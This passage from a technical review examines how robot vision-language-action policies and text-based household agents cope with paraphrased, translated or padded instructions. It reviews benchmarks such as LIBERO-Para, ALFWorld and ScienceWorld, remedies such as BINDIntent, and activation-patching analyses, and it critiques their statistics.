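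Their proposed remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes each movement with the instruction ($a_{\text{with}}$) and without it ($a_{\text{without}}$), then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary policy, and Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0.5. When a separate network trained only on images supplied $a_{\text{without}}$, π0.5's success rate on the new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of episodes in which it completed the original task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Computing each stretch of movement took about 133 milliseconds, up from 80.

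Fang and colleagues studied new tasks rather than paraphrases. The method strengthens whatever effect the words have, so it could increase the error if an unfamiliar synonym pushes the movement in the wrong direction.

### Two language tests, two rankings

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* compares six models on the language part of LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-Para. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, which also use learned predictions of how the scene will change.

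| Model | LIBERO-Plus, language | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| π0.5 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| FastWAM | 67.0% | 51.2% |

The rank correlation between LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para is 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the disagreement comes from near-ties, such as the 0.05-point gap between Cosmos Policy and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on LIBERO-Plus. A larger reversal is that Cosmos Policy leads GR00T N1.7 by 5 points on LIBERO-Plus but trails it by 4 on LIBERO-Para.

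*IndustrialVLA-Bench* attributes the disagreement to differences in how LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para reword instructions. The choice of scenes probably matters too. About 73% of the LIBERO-Plus language tests use scenes that identify the task, while LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal. A model that scored 98% on those scenes and 65% on LIBERO-Goal would still average 89% on LIBERO-Plus. Comparing the six models on only the Goal part of LIBERO-Plus would show how much of the disagreement remains when both tests use the same scenes.

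### The controls a paraphrase test needs

A paraphrase score needs the success rate on the original instructions as a baseline, plus two control instructions in the same scenes:

| Control instruction | What to record | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Another task that the policy has learned in that scene | Which of the two tasks the robot completes | Whether the words change what the robot does |
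| No instruction | Success on the original task | How far the picture alone gets the robot |

A high paraphrase score is uninformative if the robot keeps doing the original task under both controls. If the robot switches tasks when told to, a high score is good evidence of robustness, and a large drop means that the new wording hurt performance. The policy must have learned the second task in that scene, because otherwise it might fail to switch simply because it lacks the skill.

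LIBERO-Goal already includes the first control, since its ten original instructions are for ten different tasks in the same scene. A policy that succeeds on nearly all of them must be using the words. For the Spatial, Object and Long suites, researchers would need to run both controls, after first training the policy on a second task in each scene. Averaging the four suites hides this difference, so researchers should report paraphrase results separately for each suite.

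## People's own wording and physical robots

LLMs wrote most of the paraphrases in the tests described so far, and nearly all of the robots were simulated. An LLM asked for variety may write sentences that nobody would say to a robot, as some of ERT's instructions show. The measured drops could therefore overstate the problem, or understate it if people vary their wording in ways that an LLM doesn't.

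### Paraphrases by crowdworkers

For *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers who had passed an English test to reword robot commands without changing the meaning. Five workers read each command as text and rewrote it in their own words. For example, "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" became "move the bottle of wine to the top of the cabinet". Experts then removed any version that had changed the meaning.

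The tests all ran in simulation. OpenVLA, π0 and a small VLA called UniAct attempted all four LIBERO suites, and a fourth policy, MoDE, attempted only the Long suite. LLARP, an LLM-based policy that moves around a home and fetches objects, ran in a simulator called Habitat 2.0. For comparison, the LLM DeepSeek V3 reworded the same commands from a similar prompt. These are the results for LLARP and for LIBERO-Goal, where a policy needs the words:

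| Policy and test | Original | Crowdworkers | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 77.5% | 58.2% | 54.8% |
| UniAct, LIBERO-Goal | 67.5% | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| π0, LIBERO-Goal | 91.5% | 78.5% | 71.2% |
| LLARP, Habitat 2.0 | 98.3% | 83.7% | 97.4% |

Moskalenko and colleagues summarise the effect of human paraphrases as a drop of nearly 20%. Averaged over all their tests, the drop is 18.0 percentage points, or 22% in relative terms. On LIBERO-Goal alone it is 19.4 points.

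Each LIBERO figure is reported as coming from 150 episodes, which would mean standard errors of 2 to 4 percentage points for the LIBERO-Goal results. But no whole number of successes out of 150 gives 91.5%, so the actual number of episodes is uncertain. LLARP had 30 trials per task, and its results are averages over three random seeds.

On LIBERO, the crowdworkers' wording and DeepSeek's lowered success rates about equally, to averages of 60.3% and 60.8% across the three policies tested on both. Odd LLM phrasing alone therefore doesn't explain the drops. In Habitat, LLARP's performance fell by less than 1 point with DeepSeek's paraphrases but by 14.6 points with the crowdworkers', so a test using only DeepSeek's would have missed nearly all of the loss. Moskalenko and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety in how people described locations and actions.

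The crowdworkers had the original sentence in front of them, which probably kept their wording close to it. π0 succeeded twice as often on their LIBERO-Goal paraphrases as on those from LIBERO-Plus, some of which replace an object's name with a description. Someone in a kitchen who wants the stove on has no original sentence to work from. A better test of how people talk would be to show them the scene before and after the task and ask what they would say to the robot.

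### Remarks around the command

People also surround a request with other talk. Moskalenko and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write irrelevant text, which they put before or after the original command. The success rates below are for LIBERO-Goal:

| Added text | Example | OpenVLA | UniAct | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.5% | 67.5% | 91.5% |
| One linking word | "moreover" | 67.6% | 62.5% | 91.6% |
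| Random remark, 3–5 words | "nostalgia strikes after dinner" | 43.5% | 39.5% | 77.9% |
| Random remark, 7–10 words | "she felt silly dancing barefoot to her favorite songs" | 18.9% | 28.5% | 44.8% |
| Description of an object | "hammer has a metal head" | 30.4% | 30.5% | 68.8% |
| Command the robot can't carry out | "bite into the soft plum" | 28.0% | 28.3% | 59.6% |
| Location of an object | "the bowl is in the basket" | 25.5% | 16.0% | 55.6% |

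According to the paper's abstract, random text lowers performance by at most 10%, while text of the same length that resembles a command lowers it by around 50%. Those figures describe LLARP, which fell from 98.3% to 90.8% with a short random remark and to 46.2% with an object's location. But OpenVLA lost 34 points on LIBERO-Goal from a few random words, far more than the abstract's figure for random text.

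How closely an added remark resembled a command mattered most where the policy needed the words of the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, a remark about an object's location lowered success by 21 points more than a short random remark did. In the other three suites, the difference was about 5 points. In one Habitat episode, LLARP was told to find a lid and move it to the black table. When the remark "On the sofa there's an apple" was added, it went to the sofa and then picked up a series of wrong objects.

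Some of these sentences would confuse a person too. The LIBERO versions omit punctuation to match the training sentences, so a policy received "the bowl is in the basket put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". "Bite into the soft plum" is a second command, so strictly it changes the request. The random remarks are a fairer test, because a listener would know to ignore them.

### The same instruction in other languages

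Translation changes nearly every word of an instruction but keeps the request. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) machine-translated the LIBERO instructions into four languages. They also made mixed versions, in which an LLM put one to three of the nouns or verbs back into English. The table shows LIBERO-Goal results for π0.5 and for a policy built on Qwen3-VL, a VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a GR00T-style action module.

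| Policy and wording | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, translated | 94.0% | 16.0% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| π0.5, mixed | – | 77.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 60.5% | – |
| Qwen3-VL policy, translated | 97.5% | 95.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL policy, mixed | – | 98.5% | 67.0% | 62.5% | 67.5% | – |

π0.5 succeeded no more often with a French instruction than with an empty one. Restoring a few English words recovered most of the lost success, which fits LIBERO-Para's finding that policies depend on a few familiar nouns. Nearly all the success rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 episodes per suite. With that few episodes, the small differences among French, Russian and Arabic mean little.

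The Qwen3-VL policy did almost as well in Chinese as in English, although its robot training used only English instructions. So fine-tuning on a few fixed sentences doesn't always make a policy depend on their exact wording. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to the Chinese text in Qwen's original training. In a related Qwen3-VL policy, they found that the internal features for English and Chinese instructions were close together, while those for the other languages were further away.

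They then trained the Qwen3-VL policy further on image questions in all five languages, rewarding it for producing similar features for translations of the same sentence. Success in French rose from 10.5% to 77.5%. An appendix indicates that the training data also included translated benchmark instructions, so the policy may have been trained on the test sentences.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, tested instructions in nine languages other than English, again in simulation. π0.5's average success rate over the four LIBERO suites fell from 96.9% to between 55.4% and 61.2%, depending on the language. The drop was much larger on LIBERO-Goal, where success fell from 97.6% to between 11.4% and 16.8%. The reported rates are consistent with 500 episodes per suite.

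Poor translation is unlikely to be the cause. When Dong and colleagues translated the instructions back into English, the policies' predictions matched their predictions for the original instructions 98% to 99% of the time.

They also examined 100 failed episodes and recorded the first step at which the robot went irrecoverably wrong. That step was moving towards a target in 53 episodes and grasping an object in 18. They interpret this as a failure to identify the right object or place. That is plausible, but nearly every task begins with moving towards something, so many other early errors would fall into the same category.

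The remedy adjusts the policy's internal features while the robot is running, moving them towards features recorded with English instructions, but only at the steps where the instruction most influences the movement. With it, π0.5's average rose to about 80% in every language. But full recovery in the three suites where the picture identifies the task would produce that average even with only 30% on LIBERO-Goal, so the average alone doesn't show that the policy could follow the translated instructions.

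### Rewording tests on physical robots

There is little evidence from physical robots. In the Coke-can test by Srikanth and colleagues, one wording never worked. This is good evidence that a paraphrase can make a physical robot fail, but it is one sentence for one task. Morgan and colleagues tried no paraphrases on their physical robot. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) includes phrasings written by people, but tests them in simulation.

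Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, tried more wordings. They gave π0.5 the task of putting an apple in a pan, with the apple in the same position each time:

| Change | Wording | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Put the red apple in the pan." | Succeeded |
| Synonyms | "Grab the apple and set it on the pan." | Succeeded |
| Synonyms | "Lift the apple and rest it on the pan." | Succeeded |
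| Synonyms | "Take the apple and place it onto the pan." | Failed |
| Synonyms | "Move the apple onto the pan." | Failed |
| Passive | "The apple should be picked up and placed on the pan." | Succeeded |
| Word order | "Onto the pan, place the apple." | Failed |
| More general noun | "Relocate the fruit so that it sits on the pan." | Failed |
| Short | "apple on pan" | Succeeded |
| Medium length | One sentence that adds "from the table" and "sitting nearby" | Failed |
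| Long | A rambling description of the scene and the task | Succeeded |
| Distractors (typos) | "pickup teh appel an put it on the frying pan" | Failed |
| Too little detail | "Put the apple away." | Failed |
| Too little detail | "Move the apple." | Failed |
| Too much detail | Adds the direction of approach and the gripper's angle | Failed |

The paper's main experiments used a physical Franka Panda arm, and this test presumably did too, though the appendix describing it doesn't name the hardware. The appendix also doesn't give the number of trials, but the success rates it shows are all 0 or 1, so the robot probably tried each wording once.

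If so, 6 of 15 runs succeeded. Even if wording made no difference, the original instruction would have a 40% chance of being among those six. The test is therefore very weak evidence that rewording lowers success. It also can't show which changes matter, and the mixed results for synonyms and length could easily be chance. Ten runs of each wording would have been far more informative.

The vague instructions "Put the apple away" and "Move the apple" don't mention the pan, so a robot could follow either one and still fail the test. But both name the apple, and when told to put it away, π0.5 moved its arm at random without heading for the apple. Chen, Jain and colleagues report that vague prompts generally led to undirected movement at first.

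They were mainly testing their own system, ARCHITECT, in which an LLM writes a program that calls separate tools for vision and movement. ARCHITECT succeeded with 13 of the 15 wordings, failing only on the long one and "Move the apple." The gap between 13 and 6 is unlikely to be chance. It may come from having an LLM interpret the sentence, but the two systems also find and grasp objects differently.

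Google DeepMind also tested rewording on physical robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its report on a VLA of the same name, describes four tasks in which a two-armed robot packed food into a lunch bag and a box. The robot was also given each instruction with typos, in Spanish, rephrased, and with descriptive details added or changed. Google DeepMind compared the model with two others trained on the same robot data, one of them its own version of π0. It reports that Gemini Robotics handled the changed instructions better than both, and made some progress with a new language where the others failed completely. The report presents the results in charts and mentions "multiple trials" without giving a number.

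Some of these rewordings alter the task. "Open the lunch bag" replaces "Unzip the lunch bag completely" and drops "completely", but a robot that unzips the bag only partway gets half marks under either wording. Another replaces the "right compartment" of a box with the "largest container", so the robot has to compare sizes as well as understand new words.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) extends the tests to three kinds of robot and reports better handling of changed instructions than earlier models, again in charts. For two of the robots, the earlier models had less training data, so the gain may not come from the new design. During development, Google DeepMind ran over 90% of its test episodes in simulation, having found that simulated and physical tests ranked models in much the same order. Simulation is therefore useful for choosing between models, but the drop in a robot's success rate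 when someone rewords the instruction could still differ between simulated and physical tests.

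## Text-based household agents: new names for objects

A robot may fail on a reworded instruction because of the words, the camera image or the movement. Text-based household simulators remove the last two causes, because the simulator describes the scene in writing and the language model only picks the next high-level step.

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests paraphrases in two such simulators. (An sLLM is a smaller LLM, with fewer than 10 billion parameters.) Like LIBERO-Para, which had the same lead author, it varies object names and action wording separately. Object synonyms again reduced performance the most, even though the simulators name every visible object in plain text.

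### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

ALFWorld simulates household chores. In one episode, the instruction is "put some book on sidetable". The simulator lists a bed, a dining table, four drawers, a garbage can and two side tables, along with the actions the agent can take. When the agent goes to the dining table, the simulator lists "book 3" among other things and updates the list of actions. The agent picks "take book 3 from diningtable 1". The agent has 50 steps to finish the chore.

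According to *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks across 120 rooms. But all its instructions come from twelve templates, and the nouns match the simulator's labels.

ScienceWorld simulates simple experiments, such as finding out whether a paper clip conducts electricity and putting it in the correct box. Its instructions are several sentences long, and it scores each attempt from 0 to 100.

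Both simulators are partially observable, meaning the agent sees only part of the world at a time. It has to open a drawer to know what's inside. This makes synonyms harder to handle. If the instruction uses the word "novel" and the agent sees a "book", there might still be an object labelled "novel" in a drawer it hasn't opened.

### How the paraphrases were built

Kim and colleagues took 226 ALFWorld instructions and produced 29 paraphrases of each, 6,554 in total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the object names and action wordings separately, and a program combined them. The object names either gain a word ("book" becomes "hardcover book") or are replaced by a synonym ("novel"). The synonym versions rename both the item and the place in each instruction, so "put a book in sidetable" becomes "put a novel in the end table". The nine kinds of action wording range from verb synonyms to questions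 and hints. The ScienceWorld version has 2,378 paraphrases of 82 instructions.

Some new names are narrower than the originals, such as "gala" for an apple or "merlot" for a wine bottle, and others are obscure. Three annotators from the research group checked 328 ALFWorld pairs, and a majority accepted 98.8% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, Kim and colleagues counted nine pairs as failures, including "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg. About a third of the paraphrases use object synonyms, so nine failures would be about 8% of the synonym pairs in the sample, too few to explain the drops reported below.

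### Success with new names

Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on ALFWorld: general LLMs that received only a prompt, and small Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on ALFWorld with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA.

| Agent | Original instructions | Object name kept | Word added to name | Object synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 7 billion parameters | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
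| StraTA, 7 billion | 92.1% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| PPO, 7 billion | 86.0% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 10.6% |
| GRPO, 7 billion | 75.8% | 68.4% | 66.2% | 19.7% |
| StraTA, 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 84.4% | 71.3% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 3, 24 billion, prompted | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, prompted | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion, prompted | 63.9% | 59.9% | 58.0% | 30.1% |
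| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, prompted | 54.0% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, prompted | 31.4% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 2.8% |

The last three columns average over different action wordings. Across all 29 kinds of paraphrase, the prompted and fine-tuned agents lost 21% to 52% of their successes. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent led the prompted Qwen3 by 13.7 points on original instructions, but by only 1.7 points on paraphrases.

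Most action wordings lowered success only a little, but questions and hints lowered it more, as in LIBERO-Para. When the object's name had an added word, the small StraTA agent succeeded on 58.0% of instructions phrased as questions and 55.3% of those phrased as hints, compared with about 80% for the action wording it handled best.

ScienceWorld shows the same effect of object names. Four fine-tuned agents with 7 billion parameters had these average scores:

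| Wording | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.9 |
| Action reworded | 50.4 to 52.2 |
| Word added to object names | 47.7 |
| Object synonyms | 29.9 |

Paraphrasing ScienceWorld instructions as questions or hints did almost no harm. These instructions have several steps, and the paraphrase changes the action wording only once, so the rest of the instruction is still explicit.

The agents' overall scores on ScienceWorld fell by 10.1% to 20.3% in relative terms. Those figures understate the effect of synonyms, because nearly two thirds of the paraphrases keep the original nouns. With object synonyms alone, the mean score fell by 41%.

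### The models can match most of the names

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on a few templates left the models unable to match new names to objects. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave each model all 82 ALFWorld labels and asked which one a new name referred to. The 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly nearly 80% of the time and the 1.5-billion-parameter models about half the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. Fine-tuning barely changed these results.

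This is good evidence against forgetting, but it doesn't rule out gaps in vocabulary for the smallest models. Each instruction contains two new names. If a model recognises each name independently with probability 0.78, it recognises both about 61% of the time, far above the 11% to 20% success rates of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter agents. If the probability is 0.5, it recognises both only 25% of the time. The fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter agents succeeded on 3% to 18% of synonym instructions, so gaps in vocabulary could account for much of their failure.

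### The taken rate

Kim and colleagues then checked whether agents failed to find the object or found it and left it there. Their measure, the taken rate, counts only the steps at which the target item is in view and the agent has not already taken it:

$$\text{taken rate} = \frac{\text{steps at which the agent takes the target}}{\text{steps at which the target is in view}}$$

An agent that takes the book as soon as it appears scores 100%, while one that has the book in view at four steps and takes it only at the fourth scores 25%.

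Fine-tuned agents scored over 90% on ALFWorld with the original object names but only 20% to 56% with synonyms. On ScienceWorld, they scored 40.3% to 87.7% with the original names and 4.2% to 65.9% with synonyms. So the agents often did something else even though the simulator had listed the right object by name, which rules out an image-recognition error as the cause.

The taken rate is a share of steps, not episodes. An agent that keeps returning to the book without taking it adds many steps to the total, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean it ignored the book in 80% of episodes. The rate also doesn't measure whether the agent puts the book in the right place. An agent could take the book promptly and still fail because it doesn't connect "end table" with "sidetable".

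Passing over the book may be sensible. During training, the name in the instruction always matched a label somewhere in the house, so continuing to search for an exact match worked. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agent cannot distinguish a match that is still hidden from one already in view under another name. Giving the agent the full list of labels at the start of each episode would test this. If its success rate then recovered, uncertainty about unseen objects would be the main cause.

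### Deciding when "novel" means "book"

Their remedy, BINDIntent, is a program that runs alongside the agent and replaces unfamiliar names in the instruction. It needs no training and makes no extra LLM calls. Suppose the instruction is "put a novel in the end table" in the room described above.

1. The program extracts the two names, "novel" and "end table", and handles them separately.
2. At each step, it records the labels seen so far and counts the places not yet searched. After the visit to the dining table, eight remain: the bed, four drawers, the garbage can and two side tables.
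3. It uses word vectors to measure how far "novel" is from each label. "Book" is the closest.
4. At first it accepts only exact matches. The largest distance it accepts then grows by 0.04 per step, so that "book" qualifies only after the agent has had time to look for a "novel".
5. Once "book" qualifies, the program estimates the probability $p$ that an unseen object would be a worse match. It does this by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard probability distribution, to the distances of all the labels that qualify. With $k$ places left to search, the probability that "book" remains the best match is

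$$P = p^k$$

6. If $p$ is 0.9, then $P$ is 0.43 with eight places left and 0.81 with two. The program decides at random whether to make the replacement, with the odds set so that the total chance of having done so by any step equals the highest $P$ so far. If $P$ jumps from 0.43 to 0.81, a name not yet replaced has a chance of $(0.81-0.43)/(1-0.43)$, or about 67%.
7. After both replacements, the agent receives "put a book in the sidetable", which resembles its training instructions.

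If fewer than three labels qualify in step 5, the program has too little data to fit a curve, so it calculates $P$ by dividing the number of labels seen by that number plus the number of unsearched places. With 14 labels seen and eight unsearched places, $P$ would be 14/22, or 0.64.

### Gains and costs

The table compares BINDIntent with two simpler methods. One replaces each name immediately with the closest label seen so far. The other asks the agent's own language model at every step which object the name refers to.

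| Method | GiGPO (7 billion), name kept | GiGPO, synonyms | Mistral Small 3, name kept | Mistral Small 3, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 89.2% | 12.1% | 76.5% | 44.2% |
| Replace immediately | 62.5% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 28.7% |
| Ask the model | 86.7% | 23.9% | 70.2% | 55.0% |
| BINDIntent | 88.9% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 56.5% |

Immediate replacement does harm because the intended object is often still out of sight, so the program substitutes the wrong one even when the instruction used the correct label. Waiting avoids most of these errors. Across the eight fine-tuned agents, BINDIntent raised success on synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 points and overall success by 7.0 to 20.6 points.

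It adds only about 0.4 milliseconds per step, compared with 30 to 107 for asking the model. Its main drawback is that the three largest prompted models lost 2.8 to 4.2 points when the object's name hadn't changed. The gains were also smaller on ScienceWorld, at 7.0 to 10.2 points for synonyms, and asking the model worked better there for two of the four agents.

BINDIntent assumes that the requested object exists, which isn't guaranteed in a real home. By step 25, the accepted distance reaches 1, the value for words with unrelated vectors, so if the house contained no book, the program could eventually turn "novel" into "newspaper". The tests include no requests for missing objects. A physical robot would also need a vision system to supply the labels, and that system might make mistakes.

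### Do larger models lose less?

On ALFWorld, the larger general models handled synonyms better. When a synonym replaced the object's name, the three prompted models with 14 to 24 billion parameters kept 41% to 58% of their original success rate, while the two with 7 to 8 billion kept 9% to 13%. These models differ in training as well as size, and Kim and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

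Outside robotics, larger models aren't reliably more stable when a task is reworded. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found that the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was less stable than the 30-billion-parameter version when reasoning problems were reworded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that most leading models lost little accuracy when instructions were reworded on τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that allow many more ways to reach an answer.

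Tests of LLM planners for robots rarely isolate the effect of rewording. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) replaced object names with vague references, such as "put a heated one in the sink" after a conversation about a potato. With GPT-4o-mini as the planner, the failure rate rose from 55.0% to 75.7%. The share of attempts that failed because the planner missed the right object rose from 7.1% to 46.2%. This again suggests that planners are sensitive to changes in object names, but these requests are harder than ordinary paraphrases because understanding them requires the earlier conversation.

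Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, gave four LLMs written descriptions of situations recorded with a real robot and asked them to choose an action. GLM-5, the largest, chose correctly under both wordings of an instruction 96.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% to 81.4% for three 7-billion-parameter models. Most of that gap reflects general accuracy. On instructions that combine several constraints, which appear to be the source of these rates, GLM-5 was 94.9% accurate and the smaller models 64.5% to 83.6%. Only Mistral 7B scored clearly lower on the two-wording measure (75.5%) than on plain accuracy (83.6%). The sample instructions call objects "object_2" and "object_3", so they contain no object names to replace with synonyms.

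A recent large model can still produce different plans for the same chore. *MobiAgent* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in two planning systems, with three wordings of each of four chores. RoboClaw, which lets the model describe steps freely, produced plans of 6, 12 and 3 steps for throwing away three soda cans. The paper's own system, which makes the model choose from a fixed list of skills, produced 12 steps each time. The test measured the number of steps, not whether the plans succeeded, and it seems to use one plan per wording, so some of the variation may be chance.

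The fixed list didn't standardise the nouns. When the instruction used "kitchen bin" instead of "trash can", the plan did too. If a planner passes an unfamiliar name to a VLA, the VLA still has to interpret it. *MobiAgent* didn't measure whether this lowered success. In a related test, *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) found that rewording the instructions a planner sent to a robot policy lowered the policy's success rate from 39.2% to 35.0%.

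## VLA-Adapter, SmolVLA and π0.5: whether the meaning survives inside the model

The household agents could usually match "novel" to "book", yet they often left the book where it was. Yin and Zhang argue that VLAs fail in a similar way. They think the model still encodes which task a paraphrase describes, but the action module doesn't turn that information into the right movement. If they are right, developers could repair the link between language and action without collecting thousands of new sentences. Retraining the action module won't recover the meaning, though, if the VLM loses it before the action module receives anything.

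They tested VLA-Adapter, π0.5 and SmolVLA, a compact VLA with 0.45 billion parameters that succeeded on only 4.47% of the paraphrases in LIBERO-Para.

Most of the experiments use VLA-Adapter because its language and action parts are easy to separate. *VLA-Adapter* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a small VLM, built on the language model Qwen2.5, that processes the sentence and the camera images together. A separate action module, trained from scratch, has one block for each layer of the VLM. Each block updates a draft of the movement using the VLM's features from the matching layer. Researchers can therefore change the language features before they reach the action module without changing anything else.

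### The retrieval test

The first experiment asks whether a paraphrase leads to roughly the movement that the correct original instruction would produce.

1. Yin and Zhang took 100 starting images, ten from each LIBERO-Goal task.
2. For each image, the model predicted a stretch of movement for a paraphrase and for all ten original instructions.
3. They subtracted the average movement $\mu$ from each prediction $a$ and scaled the result to length one:

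$$\bar a = \frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}$$

4. They checked which original instruction's movement was closest to the paraphrase's.

The retrieval score is the share of cases in which the closest movement belongs to the right task. Random guessing would score 0.1.

A second score, semantic retention, compares two average distances from the correct original's movement. $\Delta_{\text{para}}$ is the distance to the paraphrase's movement, and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is the distance to the movement for a different task:

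$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{wrong}}-\Delta_{\text{para}}}{\Delta_{\text{wrong}}+\Delta_{\text{para}}}$$

$R$ is 1 if the paraphrase changes nothing, and 0 if it changes the movement as much as asking for another task does. The last two columns show success rates over 100 episodes with the original instructions and 100 with paraphrases.

| Model | Retrieval | $R$ | Success, original | Success, paraphrase |
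|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.675 | 0.467 | 94% | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 0.516 | 0.303 | 92% | 7% |
| π0.5 | 0.941 | 0.604 | 96% | 90% |

All three models score far above chance, so paraphrasing doesn't completely erase the task. But a model could have an above-chance average and still lose the task under some wordings. Yin and Zhang don't separate failed episodes from successful ones, so their averages can't answer the more important question of whether the task is still identifiable in the failures.

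The rewordings are also mild. The test appears to use ten paraphrases that Yin and Zhang wrote by hand, one per task, such as "switch the stove on" and "lay the bowl down onto the plate". Nearly all of them keep the original nouns, and the biggest change to an object's name is from "stove" to "stovetop". Renaming the object was the most damaging change in LIBERO-Para, so we can learn little about the hardest cases from the retrieval scores.

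Some retrieval errors may be harmless. Three of the ten tasks begin with picking up the bowl and two with picking up the wine bottle, and the test covers only the first stretch of movement. A policy that always headed for the right object, but started the same way wherever the object had to go, would score about 0.70, close to VLA-Adapter's 0.675.

SmolVLA's 0.516 is too low for this explanation to be enough. In nearly half the cases, its movement most resembled one for a wrong task, which is weak support for the claim that it "successfully" retains the task's identity. Yet losing the task can't be SmolVLA's only problem, because it often set off in roughly the right direction but succeeded in just 7% of episodes with the hand-written paraphrases. The scaling in step 3 discards the overall size of a movement, so a prediction can pass the test and still be too inaccurate to complete the task.

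### Swapping in the original instruction's features

The retrieval test measures the model's output. To find out what happens inside VLA-Adapter, Yin and Zhang used a technique called activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal features. They ran the model on an original instruction and its paraphrase, with the same image and robot state. Just before the last of the action module's 24 blocks, they replaced the features Qwen had computed for the paraphrase with those for the original.

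They measured how much of the difference between the two predicted movements disappeared:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{d(\text{patched}, \text{original})}{d(\text{paraphrase}, \text{original})}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between movements. The single replacement removed 96.8% of the difference and raised the success rate on paraphrased instructions from 60% to 96%.

The inserted features came from a run with the original instruction, so they supplied the correct task themselves. Inserting them would have restored the right movement even if Qwen had lost the meaning entirely and produced the same useless features for every paraphrase. Yin and Zhang are therefore wrong to say that the result "causally proves" that the correct task information survives the language model and that the action module mishandles it.

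*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that inserting features from a clean run tests whether those features are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Features from a late stage also reflect clean processing at every earlier stage, so restoring the behaviour with them doesn't show where the original fault occurred.

When Yin and Zhang inserted features from a different task as a control, the predicted movement shifted towards that task. The action module evidently follows whatever features it receives at the last block, whether or not they match the sentence.

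The experiment shows that the last block controls VLA-Adapter's movements and that the action module works well when it receives familiar features. No single layer has that much control in the other two models. Replacing the features at the most effective layer recovered 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi likewise found that the influence of language in π0.5 was spread over the earliest layers and several later ones.

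Yin and Zhang also set three conditions for identifying a general breaking point, where the meaning is lost. At that point, semantic retention had to fall by at least 0.10, replacing the features had to recover at least half of the difference in movement, and features from another task had to steer the robot towards that task. No model met all three. VLA-Adapter's last block seems to meet the second and third, so it presumably failed the first. That is consistent with task information passing through the block rather than suddenly disappearing there.

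### Two sources of the shift

If the features from the original instruction work and those from the paraphrase don't, the two sets must differ. Yin and Zhang looked for the source of the difference in the image and the wording.

Qwen processes the sentence together with the current image, so its features for the same sentence change as the robot moves. Yin and Zhang gave Qwen a fixed dummy image instead, while the action module still received real visual features by another route. VLA-Adapter's success rate on all of LIBERO-Para rose from 46.82% to 61.58%, which is about 600 more successful episodes. A fixed natural photograph raised it by only 7.17 points, so the size of the gain depends on the replacement image.

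For the wording, they estimated 32 directions in Qwen's feature space that separate original instructions from paraphrases. They found the directions using eight tasks, removed them from the features for the other two, and repeated this until every task had been left out. The average gap between the movements for originals and paraphrases fell from 0.4361 to 0.2282. Removing 32 random directions left it almost unchanged, at 0.4386. In 20 simulated episodes, removing the estimated directions raised the number of successes from 11 (55%) to 18 (90%).

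Twenty episodes is a small sample, but the gain is about 2.7 standard errors. Even so, the 32 directions may not be how VLA-Adapter itself represents wording. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that changing part of a model's feature space can alter its behaviour as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that part for the task. The directions may also reflect particular words, because the ten tasks share objects such as the bowl and the stove.

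### Does the paraphrase's meaning survive?

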